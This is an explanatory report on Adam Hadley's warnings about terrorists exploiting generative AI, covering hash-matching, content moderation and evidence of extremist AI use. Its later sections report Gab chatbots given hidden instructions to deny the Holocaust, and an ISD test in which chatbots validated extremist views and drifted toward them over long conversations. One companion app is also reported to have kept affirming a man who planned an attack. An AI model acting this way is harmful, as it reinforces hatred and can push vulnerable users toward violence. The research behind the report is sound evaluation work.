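# Adam Hadley on generative AI, extremist propaganda and regulation

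## Who Adam Hadley is and when the warnings were made

Adam Hadley is the founder and executive director of Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works with technology companies to get terrorist material off the internet. From October 2023 Hadley warned that terrorists would exploit generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. The fear was that extremists could produce so much propaganda, in so many variations, that content moderation would fail. Content moderation means finding, reviewing and removing material that breaks the law or a platform's rules. Hadley also runs QuantSpark, a London analytics and AI consultancy, and so has both a business interest in the technology and long experience of it.

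### From a dissertation to a UN project

Rassler (2025) interviewed Hadley about getting into counter-terrorism for *A View from the CT Foxhole*, published in CTC Sentinel, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Hadley had studied physics, Arabic and Middle Eastern studies, and had worked for start-ups, consultancies and public bodies. For a master's degree at King's College London, Hadley used natural language processing (computer methods for analysing text) to study Dabiq, the magazine of Islamic State. Hadley wanted to see how jihadists quote the Qur'an and Hadith selectively, and how they use abrogation, the doctrine that one passage of scripture can override another.

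An official at the UN Security Council noticed the dissertation. In 2016, the Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee had just started a small project on how terrorists used the internet, funded by the Swiss government. Hadley told the Combating Terrorism Center that the volume of terrorist content online at the time was "really out of control". Hadley joined the project and built it into Tech Against Terrorism. Hadley was also freelancing as a data scientist for London businesses that year, and QuantSpark grew out of that work.

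Hadley and the interview's editors say Tech Against Terrorism was founded in 2016, but the organisation told Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, that the UK-based Online Harms Foundation established it in 2017 with the backing of the UN committee's executive directorate. The earlier date may refer to the research project and the later one to the organisation.

### What Tech Against Terrorism does

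Hadley said in 2025 that the organisation had a team of five to ten people and that he did not want more staff or money, because large organisations become less effective. Its analysts use publicly available sources and monitor around 100 platforms at a time for new terrorist material. Other staff advise platforms on policy, regulation and technical tools, and focus on smaller companies that have few moderators. The organisation also mentors companies on behalf of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), the technology industry's own counter-terrorism body.

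Its main tool is the Terrorist Content Analytics Platform (TCAP), which it launched in November 2020 with Canadian government support. Tech Against Terrorism's *Terrorist Content Analytics Platform Transparency Report* describes the process. Analysts follow terrorist groups to their "beacon" channels, where the groups post links to files stored elsewhere, and automated scrapers collect more links from the same places. An analyst then checks that each item comes from a group within scope. The TCAP computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the item, archives it and emails the platform that hosts it, giving the link, the name of the group and a warning if the material is graphic. The hosting platform decides what to do, and the TCAP then keeps checking whether the item is still online.

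Between December 2021 and November 2022, analysts and scrapers submitted 18,995 web addresses, and TCAP sent 10,174 alerts to 57 companies. By February 2023, 82% of the items in those alerts were offline. File-sharing services received 64% of the alerts and social media platforms only 1%. That reflects how Islamist groups in particular distribute a video, by publishing long lists of links to copies on many small hosting services. The alert figures do not cover everything the analysts found, since TCAP can alert only companies that have signed up and are willing to act.

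TCAP's scope is also deliberately narrow. It generally covers only official material, produced by a terrorist organisation or its media arm, and only if a democratic government or an international body has designated that organisation as terrorist. UK law is broader and is based on terrorism offences. Tech Against Terrorism justifies the limit on the grounds that a non-governmental organisation should not set global norms for speech, and that designation lists give platforms a legal basis for removal. Official material is also easier to verify because it carries branding and comes through known channels.

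The limit excludes much far-right propaganda, which supporters make and leave unbranded. Far-right material made up about 5% of TCAP submissions in that year. The organisation made some exceptions, adding the manifestos and livestreams of individual attackers where New Zealand's Classification Office had banned them. During 2023, according to Hadley (2023), in *Disrupting Terrorism Online in 2023*, it also began reporting unofficial outlets that support terrorist groups and instructional material linked to attacks. Even so, an AI-made image posted by a lone sympathiser would normally fall outside the official category, so TCAP figures are a poor guide to how much such material exists.

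### Money, partners and interests

The governments of Canada, Spain, Switzerland and South Korea have supported Tech Against Terrorism, as has GIFCT. The European Commission funds a related project that helps companies comply with EU rules on terrorist content. In 2023 Tech Against Terrorism announced a partnership with Microsoft on a tool to detect terrorist content. The same year it announced one with Google's Jigsaw unit on Altitude, a tool that shows platforms what terrorist and violent extremist material they host.

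Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit, has relied on skills from QuantSpark, a separate consultancy. Hadley told the Combating Terrorism Center that the non-profit would not have survived on government grants and technology companies alone, and that it had drawn on "an almost pro bono pool of technical specialists". In the same interview he argued that governments were far behind in adopting AI, and predicted that a well-designed system of AI agents could in time do the work of 400 analysts.

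Few people have spent as long as Hadley looking at terrorist material online, and fewer still can also build software to detect it. But Hadley leads an organisation whose standing rises with the perceived threat, and a company that could gain if public bodies bought more AI. These interests do not make the warnings wrong, and some of Hadley's statements in 2023 went against these interests. For example, Hadley publicly doubted whether generative AI would do much for most businesses.

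### Terrorist-operated websites

At a UN briefing in October 2023, and again in the 2025 interview, Hadley discussed generative AI alongside an older problem, terrorist-operated websites, which terrorists or violent extremists run for their own purposes, beyond the reach of any platform's moderators. Tech Against Terrorism's *Responding to Terrorist Operated Websites* (2022) formally defines a site as terrorist-operated if it is highly likely to be run by members or supporters of an organisation that at least one democratic government has designated as terrorist. A site also qualifies if it espouses or praises violent extremist ideologies, whether or not anyone has designated the people behind it. Analysts look at who links to the site, what proportion of its content is terrorist material and whether the administrator tries to counter that material.

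Such sites are hard to remove. A social media company can delete a post under its own rules, but to disable a website, someone must persuade the company that hosts it or the registrar that sold its domain name, and a registrar may want proof that the operator belongs to a terrorist group. Tech Against Terrorism asks for strong evidence before it recommends removal, because a mistake would take lawful speech offline worldwide. A removed site can reappear at a new address. The organisation's *Terrorist-Operated Websites* puts the audience of 33 prominent examples at 1.54 million monthly visitors in 2021–22, and attributes the revival of such sites partly to better moderation on the larger platforms, which pushed terrorists off them.

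The count rose from 212 in July 2022 to over 300 in October 2023 and 400 in July 2025. The trend is probably real, but the figures are not fully comparable, because the 2022 definition includes groups that no government has designated, whereas Hadley described the later totals as sites belonging to designated organisations. The UK government's *Voluntary guidance for internet infrastructure providers on preventing terrorism online* also uses the term and asks providers to make the sites less accessible.

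### The briefing of 19 October 2023

Hadley addressed the UN Security Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee twelve days after Hamas attacked Israel. The open meeting was about countering terrorist narratives, and Hadley's session dealt with partnerships between governments and companies. Two days earlier, the committee's executive directorate had held a separate briefing on AI, which the United Nations' *CTED holds briefing on artificial intelligence and the potential risks and opportunities* (2023) records. At the open meeting, Fink (2023), GIFCT's executive director, called convincing fake audio and video from extremists a key area of concern.

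Hadley said much less about generative AI. Hadley told the committee that terrorists are opportunists and "will exploit new technologies as they emerge, like generative AI". Hadley said the risk needed mitigating, but "focus should not shift entirely from countering proven tactics". Most of the rest of the speech was about those tactics. Tech Against Terrorism was tracking over 300 websites that designated groups had created, and more than 30 infrastructure providers were keeping them online. In the Israel-Hamas conflict, much of the terrorist content on social media and messaging apps came from one app, which Hadley did not name. This content was graphic and used images of victims and attacks. A single messaging app was also a major channel for a designated terrorist organisation, with over 700,000 subscribers. Hadley said the problems of 2016 "are still there today".

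The Russian delegation then asked about consistency in what platforms remove. Hadley defended the organisation's restriction to officially branded material from designated groups, conceding that this left out a large amount of other content. Hadley argued that there was so much egregious official material that "the perfect should not be the enemy of the good". Hadley wanted companies to enforce their own terms of service and be held accountable when they did not, but also warned that governments could use counter-terrorism as a political weapon and press platforms to remove material that was not terrorist. As a remedy, Hadley proposed that platforms publish more about what they remove and governments publish more about what they ask platforms to remove.

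### The sequence of statements

The main statements on generative AI run from that briefing to the summer of 2026. In the list below, the name after a date shows whether the words are Hadley's or the organisation's. Entries without a name are UK policy events.

- 19 October 2023, Hadley: the UN briefing names generative AI as something terrorists will exploit and puts the stress on existing tactics.
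- 26 October 2023: the Online Safety Act, which gives online services duties to deal with illegal content, receives royal assent.
- 1–2 November 2023: the UK government hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Hadley's warnings coincided with it.
- November 2023, Tech Against Terrorism: the organisation publishes a briefing paper, *Early Terrorist Adoption of Generative AI*.
- 9 November 2023, Hadley: in an interview with WIRED, which The Jerusalem Post's *Generative AI sees spike in extremists propaganda use amidst Israel-Hamas war* quotes, Hadley says AI-altered images could wreck hash-sharing, the pooling of fingerprints of known terrorist material. The time frame is "six months or so".
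- Eve of the Paris Peace Forum, November 2023, Hadley: at a dinner with President Macron, in remarks printed in Tech Against Terrorism's *The Global Governance of AI* (2023), Hadley questions the excitement about generative AI and asks for attention to fundamentals.
- 11 February 2024, Hadley: The Times quotes Hadley on chatbots from Gab, a social network, one of which imitated Hitler. In Tech Against Terrorism's *Hitler chatbot ‘a clear security threat’ amid radicalisation fears* (2024), Hadley says the potential weaponisation of chatbots is "well under way".
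- February 2024, Hadley: commenting to WIRED on chatbots with instructions to deny the Holocaust, in Tech Against Terrorism's *Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust*, Hadley calls for content moderation in generative AI "bolstered by comprehensive legislation".
- February 2024, Tech Against Terrorism: in its submission to Ofcom, Tech Against Terrorism (2024) rates generative AI a high risk, while describing terrorist use as probably still experimental.
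- 2024, both: OpenAI publishes its first report on misuse of its models. In Tech Against Terrorism's *OpenAI Report Highlights Need to Tackle Disinformation Actors*, Hadley welcomes it as "a crucial first step"; the claim that the threat landscape has changed permanently is the organisation's.
- 20 June 2024, Hadley: in Tech Against Terrorism's *Neo-Nazis and AI* (2024), Hadley says generative AI can run fake accounts as well as make content, so that extremists could produce and spread it on a large scale.
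- July 2025, Hadley: in the CTC Sentinel interview Hadley says "we haven't seen a big shift with AI".
- 1 July 2026, both: the organisation launches a test of how far AI models help would-be attackers. In Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), Hadley calls the results "not acceptable".

In November 2023, Hadley made two statements at almost the same time that seem to contradict each other. He told WIRED that generative AI might break the industry's best automated defence. He told President Macron that terrorist use of generative AI was not his organisation's particular concern "at present", although Hamas and Hezbollah were trying out image tools, and that websites and one messaging app were more pressing. He also compared the mood to the previous year's alarm over the metaverse.

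The WIRED warning was conditional and about the near future, while the Paris remarks described the present. In the year-end review, Hadley described the spread of terrorist-operated websites as the more worrying current trend and generative AI as "what worries us most looking ahead". Hadley continued to discuss the websites afterwards, and Tech Against Terrorism's *Beyond Content Moderation* (2025) reports an address to the Internet Governance Forum on what infrastructure providers should do about them.

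Hadley's chatbot comments of February 2024 are harder to fit into this account. By then he was describing weaponisation as already happening and calling it a clear security threat. In the same month, the organisation told Ofcom that engagement with generative AI was likely to be in an experimental phase. The two statements are not strictly inconsistent, since an experiment can be dangerous, but the newspaper quotation is the stronger claim and needs more evidence.

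## How generative AI could defeat content moderation

In November 2023, Hadley warned WIRED specifically about the threat to hash-sharing. The Jerusalem Post quoted Hadley as saying that terrorists who used generative AI to alter images in large numbers "could well destroy hash-sharing as a solution". Hadley added, "Give it six months or so", and called the possibility that terrorists would be altering images to break hashing "really concerning".

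The six months referred to when terrorists might be trying this. Hadley did not say that hashing would have failed by then.

### How hash-matching works

Hash-matching finds copies of files that somebody has already judged to be terrorist content. It works like this:

1. An analyst or moderator finds a file, such as an execution video, and confirms that it is terrorist content.
2. Software computes a hash from the file.
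3. The hash goes into a database that many platforms share. The file itself does not have to travel with it.
4. When someone uploads a file to one of those platforms, the platform computes its hash and compares it with the database.
5. If the hashes match, the platform removes the file or sends it to a moderator.

Dozens of services can therefore act on one person's judgement. After an attack, for example, Microsoft takes in hashes from GIFCT's database to find the footage as it spreads. It also uses hash-matching so that terrorist content it has removed does not reappear.

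Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) describes two kinds of hash. A cryptographic hash identifies exact copies. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, so false matches are extremely rare, but any edited copy goes undetected. A perceptual hash stays similar when the image stays similar. In Ofcom's simplified example, software turns a picture grey, shrinks it, divides it into a grid of 25 squares and assigns each square a 1 or a 0 depending on whether it is brighter or darker than the average. Resizing the picture slightly leaves most of the squares, and so most of the digits, unchanged. Meta's perceptual hash, PDQ, has 256 digits and uses a more elaborate calculation.

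A platform that uses perceptual hashes has to decide how many digits can differ before two files no longer count as a match. The toy example below uses 16-digit hashes.

| File | Hash | Digits that differ | Tolerance of 3 | Tolerance of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known image | 0100 1010 1011 0110 | | | |
| Lightly altered copy | 0100 1110 1011 0010 | 2 | Caught | Caught |
| Heavily altered copy | 1100 0010 1101 0101 | 6 | Missed | Caught |

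Raising the tolerance to 6 catches both copies, but it also catches more innocent pictures. Of the 65,536 possible hashes of this length, 697 differ from the known image's hash by 3 digits or fewer, so an unrelated picture with a random hash would have about a 1% chance of matching. At a tolerance of 6, the number rises to 14,893 and the chance to 23%. Real hashes are much longer and chance matches much rarer, but platforms face the same trade-off. So when platforms decide how much human review they need, Ofcom's *draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* tells them to consider whether they have set their matching to catch more.

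Hashes of this kind record what a picture looks like, not what it means. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photographs of different hamburgers might.

Video is harder to match than still images or documents. A video consists of thousands of images and a soundtrack, so the software needs a threshold for how much of it must match. Tech Against Terrorism told Ofcom in February 2024 that any edit to a video makes perceptual hashing less reliable. This is a particular problem with attackers' livestreams, which people often shorten or edit before reposting. The organisation thought hash-matching was probably far more accurate for PDFs, text and images than for video and audio.

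### The six risks

Tech Against Terrorism's briefing paper of November 2023 set out six ways extremists could exploit generative AI. *Terrorist Use of Generative AI*, an explainer on the organisation's website, lists the same six. Some would make known files harder to recognise, and others would mainly create more work for human moderators.

| Risk | What extremists could do | What comes under strain |
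|---|---|---|
| Media spawning | Turn one image or video into thousands of altered versions | Recognition of known files |
| Variant recycling | Rework old propaganda into "new" versions | Recognition of known files |
| Subverting moderation | Design propaganda to get past existing checks | Recognition of known files, and other automated checks |
| Automated translation | Put a text into many languages soon after publication | Human reviewers, especially those with rare languages |
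| Fully synthetic propaganda | Create speeches, images or interactive environments from nothing | Human reviewers, because no hash exists yet |
| Personalised propaganda | Adapt messages to particular groups of possible recruits | Human reviewers, less directly |

Media spawning and variant recycling are nearly the same, except that recycling threatens the value of the archive of old material that analysts have spent years building. Subverting moderation is more an aim than a method, and could involve either of the other two.

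Translation creates a different problem, because the message is not new. A moderator who would immediately recognise an Islamic State text in English or Arabic may not recognise it in Indonesian. The explainer discusses personalised propaganda in relation to recruitment and does not mention moderation. But personalisation could also affect moderation, because a message written for a small group is less likely to be a copy of something already in a database, so a person may have to read it.

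### The review queue

The two kinds of strain multiply each other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 pieces of terrorist content reach a platform every day and that a moderator needs one minute for each piece hash-matching does not recognise. If hash-matching recognises 90% of them, the moderator has 100 left to review, which takes about 1.7 hours. If altered copies reduce the rate to 50%, 500 are left and the review takes 8.3 hours, a full working day for one person.

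If AI also makes the volume ten times larger, the platform has 5,000 pieces to review each day. That takes about 83 hours of work and more than ten full-time moderators. If the software still recognised 90%, the same increase in volume would require about 17 hours.

Small platforms would suffer first. A large company can reassign staff or build its own detection software, but a file-sharing service with one moderator would be at its limit by the time the recognition rate fell to 50%. Small services also tend to have weaker defences. Tech Against Terrorism pointed out to Ofcom that companies join hash-sharing schemes voluntarily and must be able to compute hashes the same way the scheme does. Perceptual hashes also take more computing power and storage than cryptographic ones. Yet much of the material is on small file-sharing services, as the TCAP alerts showed.

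The example oversimplifies the problem. Many videos take longer than a minute to assess, and moderators also have to review innocent posts that users report. But a moderator who identifies one altered copy can add its hash to the database, which may catch similar copies without a moderator having to review each one.

Posting in large volumes can also make an account easier to detect. In the same submission, Tech Against Terrorism noted that supporters of Islamic State already relied on speed and automation to spread long lists of links. It suggested that platforms look for abnormal posting volumes, which automated systems can detect fairly easily, and use their existing anti-spam measures. These measures do not depend on recognising the file, so they would work equally well against AI-made variants. They would be less effective against many accounts that each posted a little.

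### How far the claim holds

Hash-sharing has never covered new material. A terrorist group's new video has no hash in any database until someone finds it and adds it, and the same is true of a fully synthetic image. The Jerusalem Post said that content including an Islamic State guide to using AI tools securely and several posters from a pro-al-Qaeda outlet had started to evade existing defences. The guide and posters are poor evidence for Hadley's claim because they were new, so hash-matching would have missed them at first whether or not their makers had used AI.

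Once someone has found an AI-made image, a platform can hash it like any other. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK body that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, already does this. Its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* explains that AI-made images realistic enough to pass for photographs go on the same hash list as real ones.

The serious part of Hadley's claim is therefore about altered copies of known files. His organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, was more cautious than he was. Three months after the WIRED interview, it told Ofcom that opportunities for matching files against known material were likely to "decrease" as extremists took up advanced AI tools, a much weaker claim than Hadley's "destroy". It also called hash-matching effective in many contexts, particularly where people share the content unchanged. Wells (2024), in *The Next Paradigm-Shattering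 Threat*, was similarly careful, and wrote only that generative AI may let terrorists evade hash-based removal systems.

Tech Against Terrorism also said in its submission that it could not assess how accurate existing hash-matching systems were, because it had no access to the shared databases or to the companies' own systems. Hadley seems to have based his prediction on how hashing works in principle rather than on measurements of how often it failed.

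Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, tested 21 image fingerprinting methods on a collection of nearly 99,000 images. They altered some of the images in many different ways and counted how often each method traced an altered copy to its original, allowing about one false match in every ten million comparisons. PDQ identified 49.5% of the altered copies. The best method, which used a neural network trained to recognise copies, identified 75.5%. Almost every method coped with compression and resizing, and the failures came with heavier changes. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) also describes neural-network hashes as more robust than older hashes, because they capture more of what a picture shows.

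In a test closer to Hadley's scenario, the researchers changed part of the picture in 6,000 images, in some cases by using AI to fill in an area. When they searched the collection for the nearest match, PDQ ranked the correct original first 74.6% of the time, and a neural-network method called SSCD did so 97.9% of the time. But finding the original isn't enough, because the match also has to be close enough to count. With a threshold meant to produce false matches for 1% of unknown images, SSCD accepted 99% of the images with very small edits but only 33% of those with much larger ones.

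Loosening the threshold would help, but it would also produce more false matches. In the main test, PDQ wrongly matched 267 of 26,820 images that were not in the collection, or 1%. On a platform with a million uploads a day, the same rate would produce 10,000 false matches a day. The rate on ordinary uploads might well be lower, because the collection came from a product catalogue full of near-identical designs, which caused many of the errors.

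Kazempourradi and colleagues also tested video. Two methods based on PDQ identified 58% and 63% of altered clips. The researchers had aimed for false matches on 1% of unknown clips, but these two methods produced them on 3.2% and 6.6%. The test used only 120 known clips, so the results are a rough guide.

None of this material was propaganda. The 49.5% figure also does not mean that platforms miss half of all reposted terrorist images, because the test included many heavy alterations, whereas people repost a lot of material unchanged. Still, the results fit "decrease" better than "destroy". Much of the weakness also predates generative AI, since most of the alterations needed only ordinary editing software. AI could increase the scale of the problem by letting one person make thousands of different versions with very little skill or effort.

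Hash-sharing has meanwhile expanded. GIFCT (2025) reported that its database had grown to 408,000 distinct items in 2024. Tech Against Terrorism launched its own hash-sharing service the same year. According to Hadley's *Disrupting Terrorism Online in 2024*, the service contained over 182,000 cryptographic and perceptual hashes, which platforms can load in bulk. Ofcom has also decided to recommend hash-matching for terrorism content, according to its *Statement* on additional safety measures.

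The same argument has come up over intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) on that subject acknowledged that generative AI was making the abuse more common, but still concluded that hash-matching was an effective way to detect it. *UK regulator backs automated systems to detect explicit deepfakes*, in the trade publication Biometric Update, agreed that hash-matching works on images somebody has already flagged, but warned that AI can quickly produce variants designed to get around the databases.

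### Detection by meaning

Hadley's answer was to use AI for moderation as well. Tech Against Terrorism proposed finding out how far generative AI could detect terrorist content from a "semantic understanding" of it, meaning an understanding of what the content means. It thought this would be especially useful to platforms that cannot afford to develop their own systems. In principle, such software could deal with most of the six risks, because a speech praising an attack keeps its meaning in translation and an altered video may still show the group's flag.

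Hadley told WIRED that his organisation would work with Microsoft to see whether its archive could help create "a sort of gen AI detection system" (Tech Against Terrorism, *News Mention*, 2023). The two organisations announced the partnership at about the same time. Tech Against Terrorism would give Microsoft access to the verified material in the TCAP, and the partners would use it to test and improve Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's service for detecting harmful text, images and video. The tool would flag possible terrorist content for human review. Tech Against Terrorism would use it first in the TCAP and then, if it worked, offer it to smaller platforms and non-profits. The partners also planned to measure how much the tool missed, how often it flagged innocent material and whether it was biased.

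They hoped to publish a briefing on their initial findings within six months, by around May 2024, but neither organisation appears to have done so. Hadley did not mention the Microsoft project in his review of 2024, but he did report progress on something similar. With support from Public Safety Canada, a government department, Tech Against Terrorism had developed a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that "successfully identifies and classifies terrorist content" for TCAP alerts. The review gives no error rates, so it is unclear how well the model works or whether it copes with AI-altered material.

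Hadley's phrase "gen AI detection system" could mean a system that detects whether AI made a file or one that detects whether the file is terrorist content. The Microsoft announcement was mainly about the second task, but a lot of research deals with the first, with mixed results. *X-Edit* (2025) cites studies in which detectors built for an older type of image generator did badly on newer ones unless retrained. The detectors in *Perceptual Classifiers* (2025) worked well on generators they had not been trained on, but were less robust than rival methods when the images had been compressed. Even a perfect detector of AI-made files would only partly help moderators, because most AI-made images have nothing to do with terrorism and plenty of terrorist propaganda is real footage.

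*Semantic Watermarking for Malicious Image Manipulation Detection* (2026) points out that a classifier normally sees only the finished image, not earlier versions, so it can miss harmful changes made gradually. Context matters too, because the same footage can appear in a recruitment video and in a news report. In 2023 the partners hoped that AI would be better than existing systems at telling content that promotes extremism from content that opposes it. But Tech Against Terrorism also warned Ofcom that automated moderation lacks human context and can amplify errors and bias in the data behind it.

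Another advantage of a hash match is that it leads back to a particular file that a person has checked, whereas a classifier makes a new prediction each time and may be wrong in a new way. If a moderator has to confirm each prediction, the platform still has a review queue, though probably a better sorted one. The platform saves a lot of time only if it trusts the software enough to act without human review, and for that it needs accuracy figures like those the Microsoft pilot was supposed to produce. Tech Against Terrorism now offers platforms both hash-sharing and AI detection tools.

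## What extremists were found doing with generative AI

### The briefing of November 2023

Most of the evidence behind Hadley's early warnings is in Tech Against Terrorism's *Early Terrorist Adoption of Generative AI*, the briefing paper that also set out the six risks. The organisation's analysts had archived over 5,000 AI-made items from places where terrorists and other violent extremists post openly. The cases they described were small:

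- A neo-Nazi channel on a popular messaging app shared racist and antisemitic images. It contained 360 messages, and the images allegedly came from a legitimate app in the Google Play Store.
- A far-right guide explained how to make extremist memes with AI image tools.
- A technical support group for Islamic State supporters published a guide to using ChatGPT without compromising their security.
- An Islamic State supporter claimed to have used an open-source AI tool to transcribe and translate a message from the group's leadership.
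- A pro-al-Qaeda outlet published posters based on images that AI had very probably made.
- Groups linked to Hamas and Hezbollah shared AI-made images during the Israel-Hamas war.

Supporters did much of this, rather than the organisations themselves. Two of the cases are advice to others, which shows interest more than use, and the transcription case is known only from the supporter's claim. Nobody in these cases altered a known image or video to get past hash-matching, the danger Hadley described to WIRED that same week.

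Tech Against Terrorism found little evidence that extremists were using generative AI systematically. In its explainer, it added that they were mainly using the tools to speed up work that people were already doing. It rated the risk of wide adoption at that point as low and expected the threat to grow in the medium to long term, so its findings do not support a deadline of "six months or so".

### How many items there were

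The briefing gives 5,000 as the size of the whole archive, but Mezha.Media, summarising the WIRED interview, reported that Hadley's colleagues were finding about 5,000 AI-made examples every week. Two later counts came out in 2024.

| Date | Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Tech Against Terrorism | Over 5,000 | AI-made items archived in total |
| November 2023 | Mezha.Media, on WIRED's interview | About 5,000 a week | AI-made items discovered |
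| Around the end of May 2024 | Tech Against Terrorism, responding to OpenAI | Over 20,000 | AI-made items archived in total |
| 20 June 2024 | Tech Against Terrorism, on Hadley's comments to WIRED | "Tens of thousands" | Archived AI-made images by far-right extremists |

The weekly figure does not fit the later totals. At 5,000 items a week, analysts would have found about 145,000 more in the roughly 29 weeks between the WIRED interview and the end of May 2024, but the archive grew by about 15,000, or roughly 500 a week.

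Both versions could be true. Analysts may come across far more material than they archive, and many finds may be copies of the same image. The interview took place a month into a war, when the volume may have been unusually high. Alternatively, a journalist may have reported a total as a weekly rate. The published figures do not show which explanation is right, but the archive total is safer to use because the organisation published it itself.

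TCAP alerted platforms to just over 30,000 pieces of terrorist content in its first three and a half years, according to Tech Against Terrorism's *Mapping Far-Right Terrorist Propaganda Online* (2024). At 5,000 a week, analysts would have found that many AI-made items in six weeks. The comparison is loose because much of the AI-made material came from supporters and so fell outside TCAP's usual scope.

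These counts do not show what share of extremist content AI produced, because Tech Against Terrorism did not give a total for all the extremist content in the same places. They do not give a reliable growth rate either, because an archive only gets bigger, and how fast it grows depends partly on how hard analysts look. One person can make hundreds of images in an afternoon, so 5,000 images could be the work of a few dozen people.

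*Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) cites an analysis of posts on X by a range of British far-right groups and personalities between January and May 2025, which found that about 2% of the posts featured AI-generated content. These were not terrorist organisations, and X is only one platform, but Wells considers AI-made propaganda more widespread on the violent far right than among jihadists.

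The number of items is also a poor guide to how many people see them. Neo-Nazi networks used voice-cloning tools to make English versions of Hitler's speeches, which they posted on TikTok, X, Instagram and YouTube. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, cites a count by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, that put the videos at over fifty million views by September 2024. That figure does not show how many people the videos persuaded. The videos kept getting past moderators, partly because they avoided overt extremist symbols. This failure of moderation did not depend on overwhelming moderators with volume.

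### The Gab chatbots

In early 2024, Gab, which is known for its far-right users, offered chatbots that played different characters, including Hitler. Some had instructions to deny the Holocaust. An operator can make a chatbot like this by giving an existing language model written instructions, which users normally do not see, about what character to play and what to claim.

Hadley told The Times that the weaponisation of chatbots appeared to be well under way and was "a clear security threat". He put it more strongly to WIRED, calling it "not just a possibility but a reality", as Tech Against Terrorism records. But he described radicalisation only as something chatbots could do, telling The Times that they "can radicalise" and listing it for WIRED among their "potential uses". He also called the chatbots "rudimentary".

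Gab had made extremist chatbots available to anyone. That was new and worrying, but Hadley did not point to anyone the chatbots had radicalised. It is fair to call them a threat because of what they could do, but their potential is not evidence that they had caused harm.

ISD later tested Gab's chatbot Arya alongside nine mainstream systems (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, 2026). The nine were six general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and three AI companions, which simulate a friend or partner. Two analysts held separate conversations with each system about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. On each subject, they played a curious user, a user who already held extremist views and a user who wanted to act on them. The 180 conversations had ten prompts each and produced 1,800 responses.

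The analysts scored every response from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk). A 4 meant the chatbot clearly validated or reinforced harmful beliefs, and a 5 meant it endorsed or facilitated harm. The table shows how many responses scored 4 or more.

| Type of system | Responses | Scored 4 or 5 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gab's Arya | 180 | 162 | 90% |
| Three companions | 540 | 33 | 6.1% |
| Six mainstream general-purpose chatbots | 1,080 | 21 | 1.9% |

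Arya often added conspiracy theories that the user had not asked about. Among the mainstream systems, Nomi, an AI companion, gave 22 of the high-risk responses and Gemini gave 14, while ChatGPT and Claude gave none. The mainstream systems also got worse as conversations went on, with the average score rising from 1.6 at the first prompt to 2.1 at the tenth. In some conversations, Nomi rejected extremist claims at first but had adopted them by the end. The systems did not become more careful when a user talked about taking action. The average score was 1.8 for the curious user and 1.7 for the one who wanted to act.

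The researchers set up the companions to be "edgy", "judgement-free" and "unafraid to speak the truth", which may have raised their scores. Analysts could also press harder when they noticed a weakness. Above all, the users were researchers playing a part, so the study records the companions' replies but not their effect on real users. Dukić and colleagues acknowledge that data linking such conversations to real-world action is limited.

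They do describe one case that suggests a connection. A man who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II at Windsor in 2021 had a long attachment to a "girlfriend" on Replika, a companion app. He came to believe she was an angelic being guiding his destiny. The chatbot did not explicitly advocate terrorism, but it kept affirming him. Replika is an ordinary commercial product, and the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation has suggested that mainstream systems may pose a greater risk than chatbots built by terrorists, because so many more people use them. Gab's chatbots were far more extreme but may not have been the most worrying. That could change if more people use Arya, which Apple and Google admitted to their app stores in February 2026.

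### Hadley's assessment in July 2025

By the summer of 2025 Hadley was saying that AI had improved some of the content terrorists shared but had not caused a big shift. He told the Combating Terrorism Center that people should separate what terrorists could do in theory from what they do, and ask what explains the gap. He said terrorists' use of the internet was "pretty similar to what it has been for quite a long time". They shared content, talked to each other, looked for bomb-making instructions and did basic reconnaissance.

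The trend that most concerned Hadley was personalised content that draws people into extremism and then towards action. He put this at 0.01% of activity but did not explain how he arrived at the figure, so it is best read as "very rare". The figure covers only personalised content, not all terrorist activity that involves AI.

Hadley thought the debate about AI was drawing attention away from more basic problems. The 400 terrorist-operated websites on his organisation's list held terabytes of freely accessible material, and "very little" was being done about them. Major social media platforms also still carried obvious terrorist content.

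He then said, "Not wanting to contradict myself", and warned about agentic AI, which can carry out tasks with little supervision. He said it would make it easy for one person to run a network of 10,000 automated social media profiles. Terrorists could then create tens of thousands of accounts and produce content "with abundance". He said this was "not so far away".

The six months in Hadley's WIRED warning ended in May 2024. More than a year later, he reported no wave of altered images designed to defeat hash-matching, and he did not repeat the warning. His 2025 assessment is much closer to what he told the UN in October 2023, when he asked governments not to neglect proven tactics. He had therefore held the cautious view all along, though some of his comments to journalists were more alarming.

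Hadley's comments on bots are also hard to reconcile. In June 2024 he told WIRED that generative AI "is used to create and manage bots that operate fake accounts". A year later, he described large automated networks as a threat "down the line". He may have meant that a few extremists were already running small numbers of bots and that networks of thousands were still to come. If so, he should have given some indication of scale in 2024.

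### The case for slow adoption

Independent researchers mostly reached similar conclusions about propaganda. In March 2024 Wells, a former head of research at the UN directorate that backed Tech Against Terrorism, found relatively few signs that terrorists were exploiting generative AI. He thought this unsurprising because the tools had only recently become widely available. That explanation was weaker by September 2025, but Wells still described adoption as largely "ad hoc and experimental". He found little evidence of a surge in extremist material, better targeting or more effective propaganda.

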